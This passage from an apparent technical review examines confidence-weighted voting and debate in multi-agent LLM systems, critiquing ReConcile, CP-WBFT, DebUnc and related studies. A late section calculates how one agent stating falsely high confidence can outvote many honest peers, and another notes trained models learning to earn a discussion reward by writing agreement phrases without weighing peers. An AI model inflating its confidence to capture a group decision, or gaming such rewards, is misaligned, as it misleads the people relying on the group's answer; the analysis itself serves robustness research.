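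The weight also depends on the number of options. On a yes/no question, an agent that is right 40% of the time has a weight of −0.41, so its vote counts against the answer it gave. None of the four rules can count a vote this way, because they treat every vote as support. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) extends the result to K options, where the weight becomes log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)) if a mistaken agent is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. With four options, an agent that is right 40% of the time has a positive weight, 0.69, because random guessing would be right only 25% of the time.

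### Agents that make the same mistakes

The proof multiplies the agents' probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are independent. Copies of one model violate this assumption because they learned from the same text and tend to share false beliefs. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time and all of them say yes. If they err independently, the probability that yes is right is 93%. If they give the same answer on a random half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, it is 76%. If they always give the same answer, it is 70%. The log-odds rule gives 93% in all three cases.

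Discussion also makes votes dependent, even between different models, because one early mistake can spread through the group. Lin and colleagues describe a method that estimates whether each agent would have voted the same way without its neighbours' messages and gives less weight to the votes that would have changed. The method needs a record of which messages each agent read, so answers and confidences alone are not enough.

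*Beyond Majority Voting* proves that equal weights are best when all agents are equally accurate, and uses this to justify a plain majority vote over repeated samples from one model. This holds if every sample is equally likely to be right, but a model may calculate an answer carefully in one sample and guess in the next. If its stated confidence reflects the difference, the more confident sample should get more weight.

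*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) drew 16 answers per question from OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-nano model on eight classification tasks. Weighting each vote 3, 2 or 1, depending on whether the model said it was very confident, moderately confident or uncertain, worked better than a majority vote. Weighting by a 0-to-10 confidence score worked best. The paper presents this as a sign that the scores rank answers usefully, not that they are calibrated, and advises testing the method on the intended task before using it.

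*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a model trained with a standard reinforcement learning reward to one trained with a reward meant to make its confidence more informative. Their single answers were almost equally accurate, but weighting samples by confidence helped the second model more. A model's accuracy alone therefore does not show whether weighting its votes by confidence will help.

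### ReConcile

Chen and colleagues built ReConcile, a three-phase system, around OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2, all current in 2023. They used different models because they expected copies of one model to share the same biases.

In the first phase, each agent reasons through the question step by step and gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1.

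In the second phase, the agents discuss the question for up to three rounds. Each agent gets a prompt that groups the previous answers, for example by stating that two agents think the answer is yes and one thinks it is no, and includes each agent's explanation and stated confidence. The prompt asks the agent to say which views it agrees with and then give its own answer, explanation and confidence again.

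The prompt also contains what Chen and colleagues call convincing samples. These are four questions per agent that the agent first got wrong and then got right after reading a human-written explanation. Each agent sees the samples that worked on the other agents, so that it can learn what kind of explanation persuades them.

In the third phase, the system takes a weighted vote. It stops the discussion early if all the agents agree. Each agent's confidence p counts with the weight f(p):

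- 1.0 if p is exactly 1.0
- 0.8 if p is at least 0.9 but below 1.0
- 0.5 if p is at least 0.8 but below 0.9
- 0.3 if p is above 0.6 but below 0.8
- 0.1 otherwise

Chen and colleagues introduced this function because models state high confidence in nearly every answer, which makes raw weights almost equal. The function is similar to the log-odds rule over most of the scale, though they did not derive it from that rule. The next table gives each weight as a fraction of the weight at 0.95 confidence.

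| Stated confidence | Raw confidence | ReConcile weight | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.56 |

ReConcile caps each weight at 1.0, which limits the damage from a wrong answer stated with complete certainty. But because the weights change in steps, an agent that states 0.80 gets two-thirds more weight than one that states 0.79. ReConcile also uses the same function for all three models and all seven benchmarks. It calls this recalibration, but the function uses no record of how accurate each model was at each confidence level. If 0.9 from one model reflects a different accuracy than 0.9 from another, the function doesn't correct for it. Chen and colleagues avoided a learned correction because it would need many questions with known answers.

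Chen and colleagues compared the voting rules on 100 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need some background knowledge. The most confident agent's answer was right 74.7% of the time, the majority vote 77.1% and the weighted vote using rescaled confidence 79.0%. In another comparison, weighted votes using raw confidence scored 78% and those using rescaled confidence scored 79%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were 84% and 85%.

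The low score for the surest agent is plausible, because picking the most confident answer favours whichever of the three models tends to state the highest confidence. The gaps between the other rules are too small to show much. On 100 questions, the 1.9-point gap between the majority and the weighted vote is about two questions. If the two rules were equally good and differed on only two questions, the same rule would be right on both half the time. Even if they differed on four, roughly the gap between the weighted vote and the surest agent, the same rule would be right on all four one time in eight. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment at least three times, but on the same questions, so their error margins show how much the models' answers vary, not how the rules would do on other questions.

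Other evidence also suggests that the one-point gain from rescaling may be chance. Chen and colleagues report both 76% and 77.1% for a majority vote on StrategyQA, a difference about as large as the one between the raw and rescaled sums. They also chose their weights by comparing five sets on StrategyQA and GSM8K, which slightly favours the chosen set on those questions. One of the other sets did equally well on StrategyQA. If two rules gave different results on 5% of questions, distinguishing a one-point difference from chance would take about 2,000 questions.

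The raw sum's advantage over majority voting on StrategyQA is also hard to explain by confidence. By the arithmetic above, the two rules should choose the same answer when three agents answer a yes/no question. They can differ only in unusual cases, such as when agents state confidence below 0.5 in their own answers or fail to answer yes or no. Variation between runs could account for the rest of the advantage.

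Other parts of ReConcile mattered more than confidence. The weighted vote scored 74.3% before any discussion and 79.0% after two rounds. Accuracy fell to 72.2% when Chen and colleagues replaced the three models with three copies of ChatGPT, and to 74.5% when they removed the convincing samples. Removing the confidence figures from both the prompt and the vote caused the smallest drop, to 77.7%. The result with copies of ChatGPT supports the argument about shared mistakes, although ChatGPT was also the weakest of the three models at the start, which may explain part of the difference.

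ReConcile as a whole also did better than its competitors on larger samples. On the full StrategyQA test set, it scored 78.4%, against 72.7% for Claude 2 alone and 71.4% for a debate without confidence figures. Chen and colleagues did not report the voting rules separately on the full set, so this result is better evidence for combining different models, discussion and persuasion than for weighting votes by confidence.

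### CP-WBFT

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave confidence a much larger role in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. Their protocol, confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance (CP-WBFT), is meant to keep a group working when most of its agents are faulty. Classical protocols for distributed computers guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of the machines are faulty, but that guarantee holds no matter what the faulty machines do.

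In CP-WBFT, each agent first adopts the answer of any more confident agent it can communicate with. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, illustrates the second step with three agents. Two answer 1 with confidences of 0.60 and 0.40, and the third answers 2 with 0.80. The averages are 0.50 and 0.80, so the group answers 2.

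The first step can reverse the result. In the example with four agents, the average alone gives "no", but if all four can see each other's confidence, the three less confident agents adopt the answer of the agent at 0.95, and the group unanimously says "yes". Whenever every agent sees every other and there is no tie for the highest confidence, CP-WBFT amounts to taking the most confident agent's answer, which was the worst of the three rules in ReConcile's comparison.

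In a sparser network, such as a chain, the surest agent can convince only its immediate neighbours, so the outcome still depends on the average confidence of the agents giving each answer.

Zheng and colleagues tested two sources of confidence. In the written version, each agent gives a number from 0.00 to 1.00, using a prompt that describes what each fifth of the scale means. On the mathematics and common-sense tasks, the number is the agent's confidence that its answer is right. On the safety task, which tests whether agents will answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, it is the agent's confidence that it should give a helpful answer. That is a judgement about whether to answer, not a probability of being right, so it is unclear why a group should follow the agent with the highest number.

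The other version takes the confidence figure from a probe, a classifier trained on one layer's activations, averaged over all the words of the answer. The probe for mathematics was a logistic regression with a test accuracy of about 85% for Llama 3.1 and 84% for Llama 3, both open models from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

The main experiment used seven agents, six of them faulty, and connected them in seven ways, including a chain, a tree and a network in which every agent sees every other. The ranges in the table cover all seven arrangements. The "agents" columns give the average share of agents that were right before they compared confidence, and the "group" columns give how often the group's final answer was right.

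| Task | Written: agents (%) | Written: group (%) | Activations: agents (%) | Activations: group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59–70 | 90–100 | 14 | 100 |
| Safety | 17–31 | 20–40 | 14 | 100 |
| Common sense | 37–47 | 50–70 | 14 | 100 |

When votes were weighted by confidence read from the agents' activations, the group was right every time, even in the chain, where only three of the seven agents ended up with the right answer. It was also right every time in mathematics and safety tests where 14 of the 15 agents were faulty. Weighting votes by the confidence figures the agents wrote worked well only for mathematics.

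These results are much weaker evidence than they appear. Each task had only ten questions, and Zheng and colleagues chose ones that a stronger model tends to get right and a weaker one tends to get wrong. The "faulty" agents were copies of the weaker model, which was GPT-3.5 Turbo in the written version and Llama 3 in the activation version. The honest agent was GPT-4o mini in the first and Llama 3.1 in the second. None of the faulty agents was told to mislead the group or overstate its confidence.

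In the written mathematics test, most of the faulty agents' initial answers were right. In the network where every agent sees every other, 70% of all initial answers were right, so the six copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo must have been right at least 65% of the time, even if GPT-4o mini got every question right.

The activation test used ten questions per task, and on each one Llama 3.1 started with the right answer while all six copies of Llama 3 started with a wrong one. In the conference paper's example, a question about fairground tickets, the six copies all answer 18 with a confidence of 0.005, and Llama 3.1 correctly answers 6 with a confidence of 0.656. The copies ran with almost no randomness, so their identical answers amount to a single vote. The experiment therefore tests only ten times per task whether a classifier scores one model's right answer above another model's wrong one. Ten successes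 out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, and a classifier that mislabels 15% of mathematics answers would probably fail on some questions in a larger test.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that written confidence can make a group less accurate. Zheng and colleagues gave the same ten mathematics questions and ten safety questions to the same two OpenAI models without asking for confidence, and let the agents exchange answers over several rounds. Averaged over the seven networks, the group answered 79% of the mathematics questions and 50% of the safety questions correctly. With written confidence and the CP-WBFT rule, the averages were 96% and 29%. The two protocols differ in more than the confidence figures, and each task had very few questions. But the drop on the safety task is consistent with a prompt that asked for something other than the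 probability of being right.

The classical limit, that fewer than one-third of agents can be faulty, applies to faulty agents that may do anything, including lie. CP-WBFT passed its test with six faulty agents out of seven because the faulty agents were weaker models that reported lower confidence when they were wrong. Its rule gives the decision to whichever agent reports the highest confidence, so it was important to test it with a faulty agent that reports falsely high confidence, and later experiments did so.

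## What agents do with a peer's confidence during a discussion

In ReConcile's second phase and in similar systems, agents read each other's confidence scores and can change their answers before any vote. Discussion achieves very little without these scores, and how much they can add depends on that baseline.

### Why discussion alone does not help on average

Choi and colleagues proposed the model of debate described earlier, in which an agent treats each answer it reads as one more observation. The agent keeps a count for each possible answer, adds 1 for each agent that gave it, and picks an answer with probability proportional to its count. This resembles Pólya's urn, a standard example in probability theory in which someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn of red and white balls and puts it back with another of the same colour. If 60% of the balls are red at the start, the share can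 drift a long way in either direction, but its expected value stays at 60%.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale if the agents it reads have, on average, the same belief as it does. Copies of one model that all read each other meet this condition. In a mixed group, a weak agent may gain from reading stronger ones, but the stronger agents also read its worse answers. Choi and colleagues show that a group-wide measure of belief is still a martingale in a mixed group.

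The theorem is about each agent's belief, but the group's answer comes from a vote, and discussion can make that vote less accurate. Suppose five agents each have a 60% chance of being right on a yes/no question. If they answer independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. If they talk until they all agree, their votes are no longer independent, and they are either all right or all wrong. Their expected belief has not changed, so they are right only 60% of the time.

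The experiments fit this account. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents that all read each other averaged 74% accuracy after two rounds, below the plain vote's 77%, and about 71% after three and five rounds. Llama-3.1-8B groups scored 69%, 68% and 68% after the same numbers of rounds, against 72% for the vote. Qwen did worst when a central agent read all the answers and wrote the next round's answer. That arrangement scored 66% after two rounds, while a single agent working alone scored 72%.

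Choi and colleagues also measured how much a bias towards right answers could improve debate. They let any agent that reached the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate, which requires the answer key. Qwen's average after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%. They then tried two rules that need no key because they treat the previous round's majority answer as correct. Under one, agents that agree with the majority keep their answers. Under the other, each agent copies the majority with 30% probability. Both improved on ordinary debate but scored at most 76%, just below the plain vote. To beat the vote, agents need information that a count of answers does not contain, and their confidence might supply it.

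### Adding confidence to the count

Zhu and colleagues make one change to this model. When an agent reads an answer, it adds the sender's confidence w, a number between 0 and 1, to that answer's count. An agent that holds belief p in the right answer, based on a total count of S, then moves to

p′ = (pS + W_right) / (S + W_all),

where W_all is the total confidence behind the answers it read and W_right is the part of that total behind the right answer. The new belief lies between p and W_right/W_all. It therefore rises if the right answer has a larger share of the confidence than p, and falls if it has a smaller share.

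Suppose an agent has p = 0.6 and S = 5, and reads three right answers and two wrong ones. If all five come with the same confidence, its belief stays at 0.6. If the right answers come with confidence 0.9 and the wrong ones with 0.6, its belief rises to 5.7/8.9 = 0.64. If the confidences are swapped, it falls to 4.8/8.6 = 0.56.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, belief in the right answer becomes a submartingale, which means that its expected value never falls from one round to the next and sometimes rises. They assume that the agents are identical, that all of them read each other, and that confidence is positively correlated with correctness. Formally, the last condition is

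E[w × z] / E[w] ≥ p,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Since p is the average of z, this says that the covariance of w and z is not negative.

The condition is harder to meet than a high AUROC suggests, because it has to hold among the answers to a single question, while AUROC is usually computed across different questions. A model can have a high AUROC because it is more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, even if its wrong answers to any given hard question are as confident as its right ones. Weighting the answers to that question by confidence then doesn't favor the right ones. If the model holds a common misconception, its wrong answers may be the more confident ones, and the discussion will make the agents less accurate.

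The proof also has a gap. It treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages, and the two are not equal in general. Suppose an agent has p = 0.5 and S = 1 and reads one answer, which is equally likely to be right or wrong. Wrong answers always come with a confidence of 0.49. Half of the right answers come with a confidence of 1 and half with almost 0, so right answers have the higher average confidence and the condition holds. The agent's belief becomes 0.34 after a wrong answer, and 0.75 or 0.50 after a right one. On average it falls from 0.5 to 0.48. The theorem needs a slightly stronger assumption, for example that right answers are more likely than wrong ones to exceed any given level of confidence. The gap matters little if S is large, since each answer then moves the agent's belief only slightly.

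### Training agents to use confidence

Some earlier systems, such as ConfMAD, correct a model's confidence scores after it produces them. Zhu and colleagues instead trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, first to state better scores and then to use them.

Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned each model briefly on 5,000 questions, using agreement between repeated samples as the confidence target, and then applied reinforcement learning on 10,000 hard questions. An earlier attempt with questions of ordinary difficulty had failed because the model was usually right and gave itself 10 out of 10 so often that the rewards hardly varied. On a hard test set, training lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.17 for Llama and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Qwen. It raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama and from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen. An average gap of 15 to 17 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large,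 although they call the resulting confidence scores well calibrated.

In the second stage, the model read the other agents' answers and confidence figures and revised its own answer. Leaving out scaling constants, its reward was

λ₁z + λ₂[z log w + (1 − z) log(1 − w)],

where z shows whether the revised answer was right and w is the new confidence. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second is the logarithmic score, which rewards honest confidence. Nothing in the formula refers to the other agents' confidence. The model will learn to use it only if doing so produces more right answers.

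The models learned to stop responding to the other agents and write only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues then added a reward for phrases such as "I agree", "but I think" and "skeptical". This brought the discussion back, but a model can earn the reward by writing the phrases without weighing any agent's confidence.

They tested debates among five copies of a model over five rounds, with a majority vote at the end. For some debates, they made the starting answers more diverse by sampling ten and picking the five that differed most from each other. This raised the share of questions on which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. They also trained a comparison model with a reward for right answers only. The table averages their accuracy figures over the six benchmarks, with equal weight for each.

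| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Diverse start | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Diverse start, trained on right answers only | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Trained with confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Diverse start, trained with confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that their methods consistently beat majority voting, which holds almost without exception for confidence training. They report eight results per model, for the six benchmarks and two individual subjects from one of them. Confidence training with a diverse start beat the vote in all 16 comparisons. Without the diverse start, its only loss was by 0.1 points, for Llama on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. The diverse start on its own did worse than the vote in five of the 16.

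They also say that confidence training without the diverse start did better on every dataset than training on right answers alone. But in their own results, training on right answers alone was ahead in two of eight cases for Qwen and three of eight for Llama. The comparison is also uneven, because only the model trained on right answers alone had a diverse start. When both started from diverse answers, confidence training was ahead in 15 of 16 results and behind by 0.1 points in the other. Its average lead, 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama, is the best available estimate of what confidence itself added.

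The paper gives no error margins, and some of the larger gains come from tests with few questions. Qwen's biggest improvement over the vote, from 54.8% to 61.9%, was in formal logic, which has 126 questions, so the difference is nine answers. The advantage appears in nearly every column, so it is unlikely to be chance alone, but it is only about one or two points.

It is also unclear how much of this gain came from agents reading each other's confidence figures. Zhu and colleagues did not test trained agents with the figures hidden, or a confidence-weighted vote among trained agents that never debate. When they started trained agents from the first-round answers of an ordinary debate, the agents corrected more wrong answers and kept more right ones. But training had also rewarded the agents for right answers, so they may just have become better at judging arguments.

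### Confidence in the prompt or in the attention weights

*DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) compared two ways of passing confidence to untrained agents. The first puts a number in the prompt and leaves the receiving agent to decide how to use it. The second changes the receiving agent's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one the model writes. It raises the weights on confident agents' answers and lowers them on uncertain agents' answers.

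In this system, a program computes each agent's uncertainty from the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote, rather than asking the agent to state its confidence. Suppose three agents have uncertainty scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. In the prompt version, the program inverts the scores and rescales them to average 5, so the other agents see confidences of 7, 4 and 4. Three agents would each get 5 whether they were all guessing or all sure, so these numbers measure only relative confidence. In the attention version, the program multiplies the attention weights on each answer by the inverse of its uncertainty, then rescales them to keep the total for all three answers the same. If the three answers would otherwise have received equal attention, the most confident agent's answer now gets half of that total.

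Yoffe and colleagues ran three-round debates among three copies of Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B. They used 100 questions from each benchmark and repeated each experiment five times. To see how much better confidence scores could help, they also tested a perfect score computed from the answer key. In the prompt version, right answers got a confidence of 10 and wrong answers got 1. The table shows average accuracy in percent, and "measured" refers to a score based on the average entropy (spread) of the token probabilities.

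| How confidence reached the agents | Mistral, measured | Mistral, perfect | Llama, measured | Llama, perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 53 | 53 | 63 | 63 |
| In the prompt | 54 | 57 | 63 | 67 |
| Attention to the other agents' answers | 54 | 64 | 63 | 73 |
| Attention to all answers, including the reader's own | 55 | 67 | 64 | 72 |

With measured confidence, neither method helped much. The largest gain was two points, and the margins of error were one or two points. The measured score had an average AUROC of only 0.63, so it was not very informative.

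If confidence scores were perfect, an agent that simply followed them would be right whenever any of the three agents had the right answer. Yet putting perfect scores in the prompt raised accuracy by only four points for either model, while using them to change the attention weights raised it by 9 to 14 points. In the experiments with Mistral, a 0.1 increase in the confidence score's AUROC went with a relative gain in accuracy of about 6% when the attention weights were changed for all answers, and under 2% when the score was in the prompt.

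Untrained agents of this size therefore make little use of a confidence figure in their prompt, even when it is always right. This supports Zhu and colleagues' view that agents need training to use the figures. Adjusting attention avoids the problem, but it requires control over the code that runs the reading model. It also works more like a voting formula than a discussion, because the reading model cannot discount an answer that is confident but badly argued. The result therefore depends even more on the quality of the figures.

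### Agents become more confident as they argue

An agent's confidence also changes during the discussion. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates between pairs of models from a pool of ten, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One model argued for a motion and the other against it. After each of its three speeches, a model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should add up to about 100, and the average over all debaters should be 50.

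Average confidence was 72.9 after the opening speeches, 77.7 after the rebuttals and 83.3 at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with a confidence of at least 75. When Prasad and Nguyen had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was equally capable, confidence still rose from 64.1 to 75.2. When they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50.0 and rose to 57.1. Showing both sides the confidence figures made little difference, as confidence rose from 63.5 to 74.2.

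These models had to defend a side and estimate whether a judge would prefer them. The figures may not carry over to agents that solve a problem together, because those agents can change their answers and their confidence should refer to the answer being right. But something similar happens when models answer factual questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama-3.1-8B trivia questions and then sent it a message that tried to talk it out of its answer. The ECE of its stated confidence rose from 22 to 42 percentage points. They also measured confidence from token probabilities on three sets of questions. In the conversations where this confidence rose after the challenge, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one 23.7% of the time on average. The messages came from a user and used deliberate persuasion techniques,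 so an honest peer might do less harm.

Some increase in confidence during a discussion is justified. If two independent agents are each right 70% of the time on yes/no questions, they are right 84% of the time when they give the same answer, so an agent that learns its peer agrees should become more confident. If they disagree, neither answer is more likely than the other, so an agent that switches to its peer's answer should become more confident only if it has seen a good argument.

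In *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, discussed 10,112 yes/no questions about cause and effect. One model, picked at random, answered first and stated its confidence, and the other looked for errors in that answer. If they disagreed, they exchanged arguments for up to four rounds, including the first answer. A model that switched to its opponent's answer usually became much more confident in it than it had been in its old one. A model that kept its answer did not become less confident, despite the criticism. Confidence therefore stayed the same or rose whichever model was right, so high confidence at the end of a debate is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than the same confidence at the start.

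### Whether the number or the argument persuades

In the *CRAwDAD* debates, a model was more likely to change its answer if its opponent was more confident. Vamosi and Forkert say it is unclear whether the models responded to the confidence score itself or to better arguments in the more confident critiques. The two are hard to separate in their data because Qwen3, which was slightly more confident than DeepSeek-R1, was also right more often before the debate (84% against 78%) and wrote longer replies (a median of 739 characters against 249). More than a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's debate replies had 100 characters or fewer, and some were just "yes" or "no", which gave an opponent little reason to be persuaded at any confidence score.

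An experiment that changed only the number and kept the argument the same would show whether the number alone influences a given model. Vamosi and Forkert did not run one, and say they lacked time to test debates without confidence figures. The closest test is the perfect confidence score in DebUnc, which changed the numbers in the prompt but not how agents wrote their arguments. Its small effect suggests that the number alone had little influence on those models. They were smaller and older than the models in *CRAwDAD*, and the result may not apply to models with longer reasoning.

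In an example debate from the paper by Zhu and colleagues, an agent also follows an argument rather than the stated confidences. The question is which phase the Moon is in if it sets at noon. Two agents say waning crescent, with confidences of 2 and 3 out of 10. Two say full moon, both with 3. One says third quarter, which is right, with 2. After reading the others' answers, one of the agents that had said full moon switches to third quarter because it finds the reasoning for that answer stronger. It then states a confidence of 8, higher than any figure it had read. Adding up the original confidences would have selected full moon, with 6 against 5 for waning crescent and 2 for third quarter. This is a single case, and Zhu and colleagues probably picked one that went well.

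### Debating only when confidence is low

Developers can also use confidence to decide whether to hold a discussion. If confidence in the first answer is high enough, the system accepts that answer, and otherwise it starts a debate. This saves computation and may keep agents from abandoning right answers.

Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, tested this on 2,407 pairs of statements from student essays. The system had to decide whether the first statement supports the second, attacks it or is unrelated to it. A "manager" agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, estimates the probability of each label. If the top probability is above a threshold, the system accepts that label. Otherwise, two agents each argue for one of the two most probable labels, and a judge running on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro decides.

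Debate helped where the manager was unsure and did slight harm where it was confident. When every pair went to debate, the debate improved 249 of the manager's predictions and worsened 236. With a confidence threshold of 0.70, only 332 pairs went to debate, which improved 84 predictions and worsened 48. If improving and worsening were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about once in 400 times. Assuming debates on these 332 pairs went the same way in both tests, debating the other 2,075 pairs improved 165 predictions and worsened 188.

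Baba and Chudziak score each system by macro F1, which averages a measure of precision and recall over the three labels. The manager alone scored 0.562, debate on every pair 0.561, and debate only below the 0.70 threshold 0.585. Gemini 2.5 Pro answering alone scored 0.578, only 0.007 behind the best system, and they did not test whether that difference was significant. They also chose the threshold from results on the same pairs, which somewhat favours the system that used it. The judge was a stronger model than the manager, so part of the gain may come from passing uncertain cases to a better model, with or without a debate. They did not test that possibility.

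The result also depended on the exact threshold. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.75 increased the number of debates from 332 to 1,160, and the score fell to 0.571. The manager had given 828 pairs, a third of the data, a top probability between those two values. If a model's confidence figures cluster around a few values, any threshold near one of them will have this problem.

A system that starts a discussion only when the first agent's confidence is low can only catch mistakes that agent is unsure about. In the *CRAwDAD* experiment, the models were generally as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, perhaps partly because Vamosi and Forkert had instructed the first speaker to be more confident. In 577 cases, discussion corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. With a 90% threshold, such a system would have accepted all 577 errors.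 Vamosi and Forkert calculate that relying on the first speaker's confidence alone would have lowered accuracy by 5.7%.

They used disagreement as the trigger instead. The second model always gives one answer, and the debate continues only if that answer differs from the first model's. The models agreed immediately on 93% of the easiest type of question and disagreed on about a quarter of the hardest type. This method takes one extra reply per question, but it can work even when the first model doesn't recognize its own mistakes. It relies on the two models making different mistakes, so it would work less well with two copies of the same model.

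## How one overstated confidence can outweigh a group

A voting rule that lets one well-informed agent overrule a majority also lets a badly informed agent do so by stating the same confidence. Under some rules, the wrong agent only has to state higher confidence than every other agent, while under others two honest peers are enough to stop it. In a discussion, an agent can also win without stating high confidence if it never changes its answer.

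### How many honest agents one figure defeats

Suppose one agent gives a wrong answer with very high confidence, and all the others give the right answer with a lower, honest confidence. The table lists the largest number of honest agents that the one agent defeats. These counts were calculated from the published rules, not taken from tests by the researchers who proposed them.

| Voting rule | Overstated confidence | Peers at 0.60 | Peers at 0.75 | Peers at 0.90 |
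|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed confidence | 0.99 or 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReConcile's rescaled sum | 0.99 | 7 | 2 | 0 (a tie with one) |
| ReConcile's rescaled sum | 1.00 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Log-odds weights | 0.99 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Log-odds weights | 1.00 | any number | any number | any number |
| Surest agent | 0.99 or 1.00 | any number | any number | any number |
| Highest average | 0.99 or 1.00 | any number | any number | any number |

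Adding up raw confidence gives the most protection against an overconfident agent. Two peers who agree at 0.75 each outweigh one agent at 1.0, by 1.5 to 1.0. But because the rule is close to a majority vote, it also overrules a lone agent that knows the answer.

With ReConcile's weights, the agent at 1.0 beats the same two peers by 1.0 to 0.6. It also beats three of them, and it takes ten peers at 0.60 to match it. Chen and colleagues introduced the rescaling to offset overconfidence, but it works by widening the gaps between confidence figures. A claim of 1.0 counts 1.33 times as much as a claim of 0.75 before rescaling and 3.33 times as much afterwards. This helps if all the agents overstate their confidence to the same degree, because it brings out differences compressed near the top of the scale. If one agent overstates more than the others, the rescaling magnifies its advantage. An agent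 can also raise its weight by a quarter by writing 1.0 instead of 0.99.

This kind of capture can make the group's answer much less accurate. Suppose the three peers at 0.75 are calibrated, the agent that claims 1.0 is right 60% of the time, and all four err independently on a yes/no question. The odds that the three peers are right are then 3 × 3 × 3 to 1.5, or 18 to 1. ReConcile's vote would return the fourth agent's answer, which is right about 5% of the time.

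Chen and colleagues also tried flatter weights, which give a confidence of 0.75 a weight of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.60 a weight of 0.3. With these, an agent at 1.0 ties with two peers at 0.75 and can outvote at most three peers at 0.60, instead of nine. The flatter weights scored 77% on StrategyQA and 84% on GSM8K, compared with 79% and 85% for the weights they chose. Differences that small may be due to chance, so there is little evidence that the steeper weights are worth the added risk.

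Log-odds weights are very sensitive to overstated confidence near certainty. A confidence of 0.99 has a weight of 4.60 and one of 0.70 has a weight of 0.85, so one agent at 0.99 outweighs five agents at 0.70 combined. A confidence of 1.0 has infinite weight, and if two agents claim 1.0 for different answers, the rule gives no result.

A developer can cap the confidence figures. With a cap of 0.95, the largest possible weight is 2.94, and one agent can outweigh at most two peers at 0.75 or seven at 0.60. The cap also applies to agents whose high confidence is justified. An agent that has checked its answer and is right 99% of the time should outweigh four peers at 0.75, but under the cap it loses to three. Because the rule uses only the stated figures, it treats justified and overstated confidence the same way.

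If a group follows its most confident agent, or the answer with the highest average confidence, one agent that states a confidence of 1.0 outweighs a thousand that state 0.9. In CP-WBFT, the protocol by Zheng and colleagues, the most confident agent's neighbours adopt its answer before the votes are counted, so a wrong answer can spread to the whole group when every agent sees every other. In a chain, the answer reaches fewer agents, but it still has the highest average confidence if all the honest agents state the same confidence, whether or not the neighbours also adopt the overconfident agent's confidence.

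Larger groups can do worse under these two rules. Suppose each agent independently has a 5% chance on any question of being wrong and claiming a confidence of 1.0, and agents that are right always claim less. A group of three then returns a wrong answer at least 14% of the time, and a group of ten at least 40% of the time.

### People who share honest confidence can also lose accuracy

This arithmetic doesn't depend on why the figure is too high. Experiments with people show that a group can become less accurate even when its members report their confidence in good faith.

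In *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010), pairs of people looked at two 85-millisecond displays, each with six striped patches. In one of the displays, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the others. Each person said which display contained that patch, and if the two disagreed, they talked until they agreed on an answer. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, which is how steeply their choices shift from one display to the other as the difference in contrast grows.

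Their model assumes that each person perceives the contrast difference Δ plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The person's confidence depends on the perceived difference divided by σ, so it measures the signal in units of that person's own noise. The pair adds up the two confidences, with opposite signs if they favour different displays, and picks the display that the total favours. The average of the total is Δ/σ₁ + Δ/σ₂. Each person contributes noise with a variance of 1, so the total has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. Sensitivity s is proportional to 1/σ, which gives

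s_pair = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

The pair does better than its better member only if the lower sensitivity, s₂, is more than √2 − 1 (about 0.41) times the higher, s₁. Two equally sensitive people gain 41% in sensitivity by working together. If one is a fifth as sensitive as the other, the pair is 15% less sensitive than its better member alone.

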